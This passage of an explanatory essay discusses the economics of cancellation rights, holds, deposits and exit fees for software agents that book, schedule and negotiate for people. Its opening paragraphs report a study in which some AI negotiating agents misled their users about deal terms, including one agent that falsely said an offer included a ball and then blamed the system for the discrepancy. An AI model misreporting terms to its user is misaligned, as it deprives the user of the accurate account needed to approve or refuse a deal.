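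The user both gave advice and had to approve the deal, so the main comparison does not show which of these raised the payout. Pan and colleagues separated them in an additional test with four of the models. With an active user, payouts rose 24.0% over the setting without users. When they removed the approval step but kept the advice, payouts still rose 22.5%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the advice. The right of approval either had little effect on the bargaining, or it won concessions but also made counterparts hold back, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

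Removing the approval step also cut the share of agents that misled their users from 13.4% to 4.3%, partly because an agent that doesn't need approval has fewer occasions to describe a deal wrongly. Approval can still protect a user who sees the actual terms. In one negotiation, the counterpart offered two hats and kept three books and a ball, but the agent told its user that the offer included the ball. The user agreed. The program then attached the exact terms to the request for final consent, and the user refused the deal, although the agent blamed the system for the discrepancy.

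## The price of the right to cancel in purchasing and scheduling

A right to cancel lets a buyer back out after signing a deal, whereas a manager's right of approval only keeps the deal open until then. Sellers often charge for the right to cancel. When a company reserves a hall but can still cancel, the hall's owner has given it an option. The company can take the hall on the agreed terms or cancel, while the owner has to keep the date free.

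The owner can charge more to cover the cost of that option. The owner can also give the company lower priority, so that its reservation lasts only until another customer is ready to sign, or refuse to hold dates at all in busy months. An agent that compares only prices will miss these last two disadvantages.

When a customer gives up the right to cancel, the discount may simply be payment for taking over a risk. If the owner passes on what it saves on cancellations, the discount roughly offsets the option value the customer loses, unless the customer can bear the risk more cheaply than the owner. There is more to gain if a firm booking changes what the owner does, for example by leading it to accept an offer it would otherwise have refused.

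### A room with and without a refund

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room for an employee. The hotel charges €200 with free cancellation or €180 with no refund. If the employee cancels with probability p, the refundable room costs an average of

200 × (1 − p),

while the other costs 180 whatever happens. The two are equal when p is 10%, so the fixed rate is cheaper if the chance of cancelling is lower than that.

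The refundable booking also lets the agent benefit from a price cut. Say there is a 25% chance that the hotel will later offer the same room for €160, in which case the agent cancels and books again. The average price of a trip that goes ahead is then

0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 160 = 190.

With a 5% chance of cancelling, the refundable room costs 0.95 × 190 = 180.5 on average, almost the same as the fixed rate. The break-even chance of cancelling has fallen from 10% to about 5.3%.

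The hotel's calculation depends on whether it can resell a cancelled room. Ignoring price cuts, suppose a guest cancels 10% of the time. If the room then stays empty, the hotel has to charge €200 for a refundable booking to match the €180 fixed rate on average. If it can find another guest at €180 half the time, €190 is enough. At any price between €190 and €200, both the hotel and the guest do better than with the fixed rate, because someone else may use the room when the guest gives it back. A guest with no right to a refund has little reason to tell the hotel that the room is free. So a right to cancel can be worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, and an agent that always took the cheaper fixed rate would miss this gain.

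For a guest who cancels only 2% of the time, the hotel would need to charge just €182. If it still charges €200, most of the extra €20 is profit.

### What hotels charge for flexibility

Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia (2024), in *Sticky price for declining risk?*, measured this gap in about 25 million Booking.com room postings for hotels in France and the UK in 2017 and in the United States and Canada in 2019. The non-refundable rate was roughly 10–15% lower than the refundable rate for the same room. One New York room cost $415 at the refundable rate and $376 at the non-refundable rate. Leaving aside the chance of rebooking, a traveller would need at least a 9.4% chance of cancelling for the refundable rate to pay off.

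In France and the UK, the gap between refundable and non-refundable hotel rates was steady from 30 days to 8 days before check-in, then fell in small steps without coming close to zero. In North America, it was still around 10% or more when the right to cancel was about to expire. The gap therefore seems to cover more than the hotel's risk, which should shrink as travellers become more certain of their plans.

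Lacetera and colleagues found a gap between refundable and non-refundable rates both at hotels that seemed close to full and at those that did not. The risk that a late cancellation will leave a room empty could explain a wide gap at a hotel that expects to sell out, but it is a weaker explanation for the others. They conclude that hotels are exploiting a common mistake. Some travellers overestimate their chance of cancelling, so hotels can charge them more for a right they will seldom use.

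Ordinary risk aversion seems too weak to explain the pattern. In a calibrated version of the model, as the chance of travelling rises from 92% to 98%, the price of flexibility falls from about 46 to 17 if travellers overestimate small risks, and from about 18 to 4 if they are only averse to risk. The estimated gap at French four-star hotels never fell below €25. This evidence is indirect, since the data show what hotels asked and not who paid it, but overestimation of small risks fits the data better than the other explanations tested.

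An agent that prefers reversible options may behave much like the travellers in this model. Suppose a company books 1,000 such rooms a year and cancels 4% of them. If its agent always pays €200 for the refundable rate, the company spends €192,000, compared with €180,000 at the fixed rate. With so many bookings, it hardly needs insurance against any one cancellation. It could save the €12,000 whether or not the hotel reacts to its commitment, because the hotel offers both rates to everyone. The agent only has to know how often its principal cancels.

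### Software that cancels and rebooks

Programs that watch for price cuts make the right to cancel more valuable. *Cancel, rebook, save* (Kmiecik and Antonio, 2026) lists several services, including Pruvo and HotelSlash, that can automatically move a customer's hotel booking to a lower price. Others sell the same service to travel agencies, whose interests may differ from their customers'. Kmiecik and Antonio note that travel agents often rebook at a lower price and keep the saving.

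Kmiecik and Antonio searched 2.2 million reservations at 628 Portuguese properties from 2022 to 2024 for cancellations followed almost immediately by a cheaper booking for the same stay. These made up 0.94% of reservations and accounted for about €1.24 million in revenue, or roughly €59 per rebooking but only 56 cents per reservation overall. The count includes rebookings by people as well as software and leaves out guests who moved to another hotel. Even so, rebooking on this scale would justify only a small part of the gap that Lacetera and colleagues found.

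If many more customers used software that rebooks when prices fall, hotels would have less reason to cut prices. A hotel that has sold 80 refundable rooms at €200 might be able to fill another 10 by cutting its price to €160. The cut would bring in €1,600 from new guests but lose €40 on each existing guest who rebooks. If four guests rebook, the hotel loses only €160 and should cut the price. If all 80 have the software, it would lose €3,200, more than the new guests bring in, so the price stays at €200. An agent that counts on a 25% chance of a price cut may therefore have a smaller chance as other agents adopt the same strategy.

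Kmiecik and Antonio recommend that hotels limit late price cuts, restrict who can get discounts, and flag bookings that guests are likely to cancel and replace. These measures respond to customers' freedom to cancel, but they would also affect customers who never rebook. A hotel could still offer late discounts on non-refundable rooms without losing money on guests who had already paid for one, because those guests could not get a refund and rebook at the lower price.

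### Longer commitments to cloud computing

Cloud providers rent out computing capacity by the hour or second, and charge less to customers who commit to a one-year or three-year term. If the discount is 30%, the commitment is worth making when the customer expects to use more than 70% of the capacity. The calculation is the same as for the room, except that the cloud customer pays for unused hours.

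A choice between terms also involves the value of waiting. Suppose a server costs €100 a month without a commitment, €70 with a one-year term and €50 with a three-year term. These are invented figures. A company needs the server for a year and may need it for another two. The three-year term costs €1,800 in total. A one-year term costs €840, and renewing it for two more years would cost €1,680. If the chance of needing the server after the first year is x, the shorter term is cheaper when

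840 + 1,680x < 1,800,

that is, when x is below about 57%. The company pays €20 more a month in the first year to find out whether it will need the server. This assumes that prices do not change. If the company expects prices to fall, the shorter term becomes more attractive.

Part of the discount pays the customer to take over the risk of unused capacity. A provider that can predict demand might also build or buy equipment more cheaply, and it can share that saving without anyone taking on more risk. How much of the discount comes from each source cannot be determined from its size alone.

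### Cash and mortgage buyers

In house sales, economists can compare the price of certainty with the estimated risk that a sale will fall through. A buyer who needs a mortgage may have to withdraw if the lender refuses the loan. That buyer has less choice than a hotel guest who changes their mind, but the seller has still taken the house off the market.

Reher and Valkanov (2024), in *The Mortgage-Cash Premium Puzzle*, estimate that American buyers with a mortgage pay about 11% more than cash buyers. A seller would accept $500,000 in cash as readily as $555,000 from a buyer with a mortgage. Their main method compares cash and mortgage-financed sales of the same home at different times. Other methods and data sets gave estimates between 8.6% and 16.9%. The lowest came from a brokerage's records of offers, including rejected ones, which let them account for differences in what buyers were willing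 to offer.

The risk of a failed sale seems far too small to explain such a premium. In a simple calculation by Reher and Valkanov, 6% of mortgage sales fail, and a seller whose sale fails has to cut the price by 10%. A seller who cares only about the average result needs a premium x such that

0.94 × x = 0.06 × 10%,

which gives about 0.6%. In a press article, *All-cash home buyers pay 10% less than mortgage buyers, study finds* (2024), Reher put the failure rate higher, at around 10%. That raises the answer only to about 1.1%.

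Reher and Valkanov's full model adds sellers who dislike risk, have a mortgage to repay and need money for their next home. It implies a premium of 3% for the average seller. When they allowed for differences between sellers, the average premium rose to 7%, because sellers in difficult circumstances need much more compensation. That still leaves about four percentage points unexplained. They found no unexplained premium in places where lenders approved loans easily or where sellers had several offers.

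A survey of 3,400 American homeowners suggests that the rest may come from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. On average, respondents also asked for 10% to 11% more from a mortgage buyer. Their answers matched the model when they knew the exact probability of failure, but they asked for much more when it was unclear, particularly if the risk was high.

*Cash is king?* also finds that the risk of a failed sale is not enough to explain the discount for cash, but it attributes the discount to the danger that a house will not sell at all when it returns to the market. Consistent with this, the discount was smaller during booms and in larger markets, where a second sale is more likely. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Reher and Valkanov criticise a 2023 model by Han and Hong in which a seller receives nothing if a mortgage-financed sale fails. When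 they replaced the model's failure rate with the median rate at which lenders turn down applications, the premium it implied fell from 7.9% to 2.2%.

Reher and Valkanov attribute between 3 and 7 of the 11 points to risk, and the remainder to sellers' reaction to not knowing how large the risk is. Buyers could save some of that remainder by making the odds clear, without giving up any option. According to the press article, mortgage buyers with relatively good borrowing profiles paid only 6% more than cash buyers. Similarly, a software agent might get better terms by showing a hall owner a reliable record of how often its principal cancels. Hall owners may dislike unclear odds less than people selling their homes do, since a hall owner takes many bookings and can average out the losses.

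### Last look in currency trading

Sometimes the seller keeps the right to back out. Some currency dealers quote a price but reserve a short interval, often a fraction of a second, to reject a customer's request to trade at it. Traders call this "last look". Dealers say it protects them from faster traders who spot an outdated quote and trade on it before the dealer can change it.

Suppose an agent wants to buy €1 million with dollars. One dealer offers a firm price of $1,100,030. Another offers $1,100,010 with last look and rejects 5% of requests, mostly because the market has just moved. After a rejection, the agent has to pay $400 more than the original quote. The second dealer's average price is

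1,100,010 + 0.05 × 400 = 1,100,030,

so the two offers are equally good. The lower quote only compensates the customer for bearing the risk of a price movement. If the dealer rejects 8% of requests, the average rises to $1,100,042 and the firm quote is better. An agent that treats the lower quote as a completed purchase will also misjudge how much currency its principal holds.

Last look can benefit slower customers if the dealer uses it only against fast traders. With firm quotes, the dealer must charge everyone for its losses to those traders. If it can reject their requests, it can offer the others a lower price. But a dealer could use the interval to see which way the market moves and keep only the trades that favour it. An agent therefore needs to know how often a dealer rejects trades and what happens to the price afterwards, neither of which appears in the quote.

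### Tentative holds and deposits

Whether an owner will grant a tentative hold depends on how many holds turn into bookings. Suppose the owner of the hall gains €50 from any booking. The company asks for a week's hold and will go elsewhere if the owner refuses. During that week, there is a 40% chance that another customer will ask for the date and be lost if the company is holding it. If the date is free at the end of the week, the owner has a 50% chance of selling it later. Without the hold, the owner expects

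0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35.

If the company ends up booking with probability h, granting the hold is worth

50h + 25 × (1 − h).

This exceeds 35 only if h is above 40%. If an agent holds two halls and books one, h is 50%, so the owner expects 37.5 and agrees. With five halls held and one booked, h falls to 20% and the owner expects 30, so the owner does better to refuse.

A software agent can request holds at five halls as easily as at two. A hall's owner usually cannot see how many other halls the agent has on hold, and has to judge how likely a booking is from experience with similar customers. One company's agent gains a little by holding extra halls, but if many agents do this, owners stop granting holds even to companies that would probably have booked.

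The owner could grant a weaker hold that ends as soon as another customer is ready to sign. Even if only a fifth of holds lead to bookings, this is worth 38 to the owner, slightly more than refusing a hold. The company pays nothing but loses the date 40% of the time. An agent with such a hold should not let employees buy train tickets, however the hold is labeled in the reservation system.

A deposit also solves the owner's problem. The company forfeits it if it drops the hold, and otherwise it counts towards the price. With one booking for every five holds, a deposit of €6.25 brings the owner's average back to €35. An agent holding five halls would lose €25 by dropping four of them, so it might hold only two. The deposit then both compensates the owner and makes each hold more likely to become a booking. Negotiated fees for leaving a signed contract work similarly.

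### When nobody turns up

Cancelling in good time at least gives the seller a chance to find someone else. A customer who simply fails to appear usually leaves the table or room empty. Suppose a restaurant makes €80 on each table and 15% of parties do not turn up. That costs it €12 per reservation. If a €20 deposit persuades most of these people to cancel early enough for the restaurant to fill the table, and no-shows fall to 5%, the average loss is

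0.05 × (80 − 20) = 3.

The restaurant gains €9 per reservation, of which only €1 comes from the deposits it keeps and €8 from tables that would otherwise have stood empty. It can share the €8 with customers through lower prices. A deposit that changed nobody's behaviour would only move money from no-shows to the restaurant.

An agent that cancels unwanted reservations promptly could produce the same benefit without a deposit. But a restaurant will drop its deposit for that agent's principal only if it can recognise the agent and trust its record.

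Sellers can also protect themselves by promising the same capacity to more than one customer. A D-EDGE study cited by the trade site HotelSpeak put hotel cancellations at almost 40% across all channels in 2018, but at 18.2% for bookings made directly with the hotel. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms loses 40% of its reservations to cancellation and cannot replace them. It could accept 148 reservations and expect about 89 guests. If guests cancel independently, more than 100 will arrive on about one night in forty. At a cancellation rate of 18.2%, the hotel could accept only 113 reservations with the same risk of overfilling.

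The guest's freedom to cancel therefore makes the hotel's own promise of a room less firm. Every guest with a reservation risks being turned away, including one who has paid in full and is certain to come, unless the hotel gives firm bookings priority when it runs out of rooms.

### Agents that block a time or leave it open

Meeting schedulers face a similar choice, though no money changes hands. In *Adaptive surrogate agents* (Sen and Durfee, 1994), the agent organising a meeting proposes times to the other participants' agents, which reply until they all find a common free time or establish that none exists. Under the "committed" strategy, an agent blocks a time in its own calendar as soon as it proposes it. Under the "non-committed" strategy, it keeps the time available for other meetings until everyone has agreed.

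An agent that blocks a proposed meeting time may turn down another meeting for nothing if the proposal fails, but an agent that leaves the time open may end up with two meetings at once. Sen and Durfee recommend a strategy based on how likely the proposal is to succeed, how many other times would work, and how many other meetings the agents are negotiating for that part of the calendar.

| Conditions | Proposal likely to succeed | Proposal unlikely to succeed |
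|---|---|---|
| Many suitable times, many other meetings | Leave open | Leave open |
| Many suitable times, few other meetings | Block | Leave open |
| Few suitable times, many other meetings | Block | Leave open |
| Few suitable times, few other meetings | Block | Block |

The main rule is that the agent blocks a time if the proposal will probably succeed. There are two exceptions. The agent leaves the time open if other meetings need it and this one could easily go elsewhere. It blocks the time even for a proposal that will probably fail if the meeting has few alternatives left and hardly any other meetings are competing for the time, because blocking then gives up little flexibility.

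Sen and Durfee only distinguish between high and low values, but a threshold can be calculated. Suppose an agent has proposed Tuesday at ten for one meeting when a second organiser asks for the same time. If the agent has blocked the time, finding another for the second meeting takes one more round of messages. If the agent has left it open and accepts the second request, no extra rounds are needed if the first proposal fails, but moving one of the meetings takes three rounds if both go ahead. Blocking therefore takes fewer rounds on average when the first proposal has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If there are plenty of other times and moving a meeting takes only a round and a half, the threshold rises to two in three.

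One of Sen and Durfee's examples shows how low the chance of success can be even with only three people. Each day has four possible times for the meeting. One participant is free for two of them and another for three, so a time that suits the organiser suits both of the others with a probability of

2/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

If the organiser has one free slot on each of ten days and proposes them one by one, a successful search takes an average of 2.6 rounds. Proposing three slots at once cuts this to 1.3 rounds. But if the organiser blocks every slot it proposes, the faster search leaves less room for other meetings, because it blocks an average of 3.9 slots for one round each, compared with 2.6 when proposing them singly.

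Agents can also wait to block a time until they know it suits everyone. *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling* (Crawford and Veloso, 2004) describes a protocol in which agents first mark times as possible, which commits them to nothing. Once the organiser finds a time that everyone has offered, it asks them to mark that time as pending, which an agent can do for only one meeting at a time. If they all accept, the organiser confirms the meeting. Each agent therefore stays flexible during the search and gives up that flexibility only for the short period when the others need to rely on its answer.

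Agents using this protocol can move a meeting even after it is confirmed. Crawford and Veloso simulated 20 agents, with 50 time slots each, arranging 20 new meetings. The number of messages stayed fairly constant until the agents had more than 100 existing meetings between them. At 120, it rose sharply because the agents had to move old meetings to fit in the larger new ones. Most of the extra effort went into finding a time for one meeting that all 20 had to attend, while moving the small meetings in the way was quick. Sen and Durfee's earlier paper, *A Formal Study of Distributed Meeting Scheduling* (1998), also examined cancelling existing meetings to make room for urgent ones.

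These agents follow a shared protocol and do not try to exploit each other, so blocking a time prevents clashes but does not get any of them better terms. With people, blocking a time might also change how they respond. A busy executive who has twice accepted a time and then found it gone may stop answering the agent's proposals promptly, or may refuse to keep a time free while waiting for the agent to confirm it.

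### Job offers with short deadlines

When an acceptance does not bind, the other side may make its offer later or not at all. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested this with job offers. They were interested in markets where employers compete by hiring ever earlier, before they know much about the applicants. At the time, American hospitals were recruiting trainee gastroenterologists two years before the job began. The hospitals often made exploding offers, which applicants must accept almost at once or lose.

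In the experiment, five firms with qualities from 1 to 5 hired from six applicants, who would turn out to have qualities from 1 to 6. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned the product of their two qualities. The total was therefore highest when the best firm hired the best applicant, the second-best firm the second-best applicant, and so on. Information about the applicants arrived in three stages, and their qualities were certain only after the third. Each group played 20 markets under one of three sets of rules:

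- firms could make exploding offers, and an acceptance was final;
- firms could make only open offers, which applicants could hold until the end, and an acceptance was final;
- firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who had accepted one could leave for a better firm at a cost of one point.

The three groups behaved similarly at first. By the last five markets, firms that could make exploding offers and hold applicants to their acceptances hired much earlier than the others. They made about 44 offers per session before the applicants' qualities were known, compared with about 12 under each of the other two rules. In each of these markets, at least one applicant had accepted a job before the third stage. When applicants could change their minds, most firms still made exploding offers, but they waited until they knew whom they wanted.

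The firms had good reason to wait. An applicant who can hold an early offer or withdraw from it will keep the job only if nothing better comes along, so the firm loses the applicants who turn out well and is left with those who turn out badly. If an acceptance is final, the firm keeps the good ones too. It also takes them from better firms, which may then feel they have to make early offers themselves.

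This is a change in the counterpart's behaviour, not just a transfer of risk, but binding acceptance made the overall result worse. Groups with binding exploding offers earned 93% of the highest possible total, compared with 96% with open offers and 98% when applicants could withdraw. The last figure excludes one session in which an applicant never accepted any offer. The differences look small partly because random matching would have earned 75%.

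The effects on individual firms and applicants were larger. When acceptances of exploding offers were binding, the best firm hired applicants of about 15% lower quality, while the second-weakest firm hired applicants of 45% higher quality than with open offers and 34% higher than when applicants could withdraw. The two best applicants ended up with firms of 10–17% lower quality. The third-weakest applicant did about 50% better, because a good firm sometimes hired them before learning that better applicants were available.

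An agent looking for work for someone would therefore need to know how its principal compares with other candidates. If the principal is likely to look better once employers know more, the freedom to withdraw protects them and discourages early offers they would not want. An average candidate may gain more from being able to give a binding answer early. But the experiment applied the same rule to everyone, so it does not show what a single applicant would gain by binding themselves while the others remained free.

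Niederle and Roth found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markets that had stopped hiring from creeping earlier had either prevented exploding offers or let applicants withdraw from early acceptances in some circumstances. For example, more than 350 American universities have agreed that students need not answer offers of graduate places before 15 April. A student pressed into accepting earlier may still withdraw by that date. But short deadlines and binding answers do not always lead to early hiring. Many economics departments give new PhDs little time to decide, yet for many years that market had largely opened at the profession's winter meetings.

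## Exit fees: commitment with a priced way out

In one version of Niederle and Roth's job market, applicants lost one point if they left a job they had accepted. The experimenters set that penalty, but two parties to a contract can set their own. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed this for software agents that negotiate with each other. In a leveled commitment contract, the parties agree on a price and on an exit fee for each side. Either side can then leave by paying its fee to the other, without giving a reason or asking for consent.

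An exit fee of zero makes the contract a tentative hold, while a fee larger than anything the party could gain by leaving makes it binding in practice. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) reports that Mitsubishi applied contracts with exit fees to an electronic market in Japan for recycling construction waste.

### A fee that covers the supplier's loss

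Suppose a company agrees to pay €100 for a service that costs the supplier €80 to provide. There is a 30% chance that the company will find the same service elsewhere for €60 before the supplier has spent anything. If the contract is binding, the company pays €100 and the supplier earns €20 whatever happens. If the company can leave for a fee of F, it does so when 60 + F is less than 100. For any F below 40, it saves an average of

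0.3 × (40 − F),

and the supplier's average profit is

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × F = 14 + 0.3F.

| Exit fee | Company's average saving | Supplier's average profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €12 | €14 | €26 |
| €20 | €6 | €20 | €26 |
| €30 | €3 | €23 | €26 |
| Above €40 | €0 | €20 | €20 |

With no exit fee, the supplier earns €6 less on average than under a binding contract, so it would ask for a higher price. A €20 fee replaces the profit it loses when the company leaves, so it earns €20 either way, and the company still saves €6 on average. If the fee is above €40, the company never leaves and that saving disappears.

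Every fee below €40 gives the same total here because the company has only one possible alternative. If the alternative could have any price, the fee would also affect whether the company left at the right time. With a fee of €5, the company would leave for a price of €90, gaining €5 and costing the supplier €15. With a fee of €35, it would turn down a price of €70, even though that is less than its supplier's cost of €80. With a fee of €20, it would leave only when the alternative's price was below that cost.

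The two sides can also share the gain. If they raise the price to €103 and the fee to €23, the supplier always earns €23 and the company pays an average of €97, so each is €3 better off than under the binding contract. Sandholm and Lesser's general proof works the same way. It applies when there is some chance that the buyer will find an alternative for less than the seller can expect to earn elsewhere, or that the seller will receive an offer above what the buyer can expect to pay elsewhere. If outside offers also have limits, the parties can replace any binding contract with a leveled one that gives both a higher expected payoff.

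### Listed events and options

The company could instead ask for a clause that cancels the contract if another supplier offers €60. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with such conditions. The parties may not foresee every event that matters. The number of combinations they would have to list grows quickly, especially for an agent whose contracts depend on each other. And sometimes only one side can observe an event, so it can lie about it, as the company could by inventing a €60 offer. But when both sides can foresee and verify everything, a conditional contract can do better than an exit fee, because it can end the deal exactly when that increases their combined gain.

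The company could instead buy an option, paying €6 at the start for the right to cancel free of charge. On average, the company would pay €94 in total and the supplier would earn €20, both the same as with a €20 exit fee. But the supplier would earn €26 if the company stayed and only €6 if it left, whereas with the exit fee it would earn €20 either way. A basic option also lets only one side leave.

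Exit fees suit software agents partly because agents often have to commit before they finish their calculations. An agent can bid from a rough estimate, work out the value more carefully if it wins, and leave if the contract turns out to be bad. It can also book a hall before it knows whether it can find a caterer for that date.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

In the example above, only the company had a reason to leave. When both sides may receive better offers, each has a reason to wait for the other to leave first, because it would then be free and would collect a fee instead of paying one.

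Sandholm and Lesser illustrate this with a buyer who needs one job done and a supplier who can do only one. The buyer will later receive an offer from another supplier, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the supplier will receive one from another customer, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 110. The buyer therefore expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier expects to earn 55. No binding contract can suit both, because the supplier wants at least 55 and the buyer will pay at most 50.

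A contract with exit fees can suit both the buyer and the supplier. Suppose the price is 52.5, the buyer's fee is 30, the supplier's fee is 20, and the supplier announces first whether it will stay. If the supplier stays, the buyer leaves if its new offer is below 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5%.

Now suppose another customer offers the supplier 80. If the supplier leaves, it keeps 80 − 20 = 60. If it stays, it has a 22.5% chance of receiving the buyer's fee as well as the 80, and otherwise earns the contract price:

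0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5 = 65.4.

The supplier stays, even though it would leave if it were sure that the buyer was staying. It leaves only if the new offer is above

52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30)/0.775 = 87.0,

rather than the 72.5 at which the new offer covers the fee. This can keep a contract alive when both sides together would do better to end it. If the buyer has an offer of 40 and the supplier one of 80, ending the contract would raise their combined result by 40, but neither leaves.

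Even so, the buyer's average cost falls from 50 to 45.8, and the supplier's average income rises from 55 to 61.7. The supplier's income minus the buyer's cost is about 15.9, compared with 5 if they sign nothing. A conditional contract that ended whenever the supplier's offer was higher than the buyer's would raise this difference to 20.2, but each side would need to be able to check the other's offers.

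Mistaken beliefs can do more damage. If the supplier thinks there is a 50% chance that the buyer will leave, the supplier's threshold rises to 122.5, so it never leaves first. This reduces the supplier's average income by only about 2, but the buyer no longer collects any fees and loses nearly all of its gain from the contract. Sandholm and Lesser show that this kind of harm can occur only when both sides face uncertain offers. If only one side does, a party with accurate beliefs gets what it expects, whatever the other believes.

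### Rules for announcing a decision

The wait also depends on the order of decisions and on who pays if both sides leave. The table compares three rules for a contract with a price of 52.5, a buyer's fee of 26.25 and a supplier's fee of 30. Sandholm and Lesser calculated the results for simultaneous decisions. The row for a supplier that decides first follows from their formulas.

| Rule | Buyer leaves if its offer is below | Supplier leaves if its offer is above | Buyer's average cost | Supplier's average income |
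|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier decides first | 26.3 | 102.5 | 47.1 | 60.2 |
| Both decide at once, and both pay if both leave | 20.5 | 90.2 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
| Both decide at once, and neither pays if both leave | 19.0 | 88.7 | 44.7 | 59.6 |

If neither side waited for the other, the buyer would leave below 26.3 and the supplier above 82.5. The supplier holds out longest when it has to decide first, because leaving then gives up any chance of collecting the buyer's fee. When both decide at once and both pay if both leave, the supplier can leave and still collect that fee. When neither pays if both leave, the supplier might leave without paying, which makes it more willing to do so.

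These differences matter less if the parties can adjust the contract. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) proves that every rule leads to the same total expected gain once the parties have chosen the best price and fees for that rule. The parties can also divide this gain in any proportion without reducing it. The result requires both sides to care only about their average gain, so it fails if either dislikes risk.

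The choice of rule can then depend on practical matters. If both sides receive very good offers, they pay two fees between them if both must pay, one if they decide in turn, and none if leaving together is free. Decisions in turn are also easier to predict. According to Sandholm and Lesser, *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm et al., 1999) shows that they have only one equilibrium, whereas simultaneous decisions can have several. The paper also provides methods for calculating when each side will leave and for finding the best price and fees.

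Simultaneous decisions also need a safeguard, because each agent would like to see the other's decision before giving its own. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each agent send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision.

### Who chooses the fee

The designer of a market usually sets its exit fees. An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, instead let the buyer propose a fee along with the price, and the supplier could accept or refuse the offer. They simulated markets with 2 to 20 buyers and up to 20 suppliers, who met in random pairs. Each buyer had a job that would cost it 50 to 100 to do alone, and each supplier could do one for at most 50. The table shows the total cost of all the jobs as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so lower figures are better.

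| How the fee is set | Agents that consider only the immediate gain | Agents that also estimate later offers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer proposes it with the price | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| No fee | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Fixed at 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 |

Both kinds of agent did worst with no exit fee. Agents left contracts four times as often with no fee as with a fee of 10. They did slightly worse with a fee of 40 than with a fee of 20, probably because the higher fee kept them in the first contract they happened to sign.

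Negotiated fees did best, even though each agent pursued only its own gain. Buyers tended to pair low prices with high fees, since a buyer that has found a bargain benefits from keeping the supplier. But An and Lesser programmed the agents' strategies, and agents with other strategies might choose worse fees. Agents that looked ahead produced higher costs than short-sighted ones because they turned down more contracts.

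### Bargaining with several sellers at once

A buyer that can leave a provisional deal can keep looking for a better one. In Nguyen and Jennings's *Coordinating multiple concurrent negotiations*, a buyer bargains with several sellers at once, so that a good price from one strengthens its position with the others. In this early version of their system, the buyer can collect provisional deals, keep the best one at the deadline and drop the rest without paying a fee, but the sellers cannot leave.

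Nguyen and Jennings, in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, considered this unrealistic and gave both sides the right to leave for a fee. The buyer still bargains with every seller, but now holds only one provisional deal at a time and switches only if a new deal is worth more than the current one plus the fee. The fee is a percentage of the deal's value and rises linearly from the agreement to the deadline, because a replacement is harder to find near the end.

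For example, a deal worth €580 to the buyer might have an exit fee that rises steadily from 5% to 10% by the deadline. Three quarters of the way through, the fee is 8.75%, or about €51. Sandholm and Lesser also recommend fees that rise with time, because agents that can leave cheaply may otherwise keep signing and cancelling the same contracts.

Nguyen and Jennings tested fees from 5% to 100% with three types of seller. Loyal sellers never left, loose sellers left whenever they received a better offer, and an intermediate type left half the time. As the fee rose, the buyer's average result, on a scale where 1 is the best possible deal, fell from 0.63 to 0.40 with loyal sellers and from 0.61 to 0.46 with loose sellers. The share of negotiations with loose sellers that ended in a deal also fell, from 97% to 84%.

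High fees kept the buyer in early deals when it could have had better ones later. If the seller then left, the buyer had little time to find another. At the highest fees, the buyer did better with loose sellers than with loyal ones because it collected fees from those that left. But the experiment was a poor test of whether higher fees would make sellers more reliable, because the outside offers to sellers always had the highest possible value. Even a large fee would probably not have kept a loose seller from leaving.

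A patient buyer accepted an improved deal only if it also compared well with what the buyer expected other sellers to offer next. It got better terms than a buyer that accepted any improvement, and it completed at least as many deals because fewer sellers had a chance to back out. Nguyen and Jennings advise a buyer that wants more deals to be less patient, but their own results do not support this advice.

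They suggest as future work that a buyer could hold several deals and leave most of them near the deadline. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the fee. Suppose a hall is worth €100 more to the company than its fallback, and each owner has a 20% chance of leaving. With one contract, this risk costs the company €20 on average. With two, the company ends up without a hall 4% of the time, for an average loss of €4. The second contract is therefore worth €16, ignoring any fees the owners pay. Both owners stay 64% of the time, and the company then has to pay to leave one of the halls, so a second contract is worthwhile if the fee is below €16/0.64 = €25.

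In *Strategic agents for multi-resource negotiation*, An, Lesser and Sim (2010) designed agents that adjust the number of tentative agreements they hold. These agents need several resources to complete a task, so failing to get one can make the others useless.

### A reputation for leaving

Leaving a contract can cost a company more than the fee if other parties notice. Teague and Sonenberg's *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts* examines agents that can leave a contract for a fee but also consider the value of a reputation for reliability in later deals. These agents may also consider how others have behaved in the past.

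In the example of the €100 service, the company saves €20 by paying the €20 fee and leaving for the €60 offer. If suppliers respond by charging it €2 more on each of its next 12 contracts, leaving costs it another €24. The company then stays and forgoes the saving, although the fee would have fully compensated the supplier. Suppliers would have no reason to add the €2 if they distinguished customers who pay the agreed fee to leave from customers who break their word.

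Reputation is more useful when the fee is too low. With a fee of €5 and the same €24 in later costs, the company leaves only for an offer below €71. It still takes the €60 offer but no longer takes the €90 one, and leaving for €90 would have cost the supplier more than the company gained. However, a company's reputation for leaving can make the other side wait longer to leave, in the hope that the company will go first and pay the fee.

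### Collecting the fee and choosing its size

An exit fee works only if the party that leaves pays it. If the supplier expects to collect a €20 fee only half the time, the fee is worth €10 to it, and its average profit falls to €17. It will ask for a higher price from every customer it doubts will pay the fee, including those who would have paid. An agent can remove the doubt by depositing the fee with a third party in advance.

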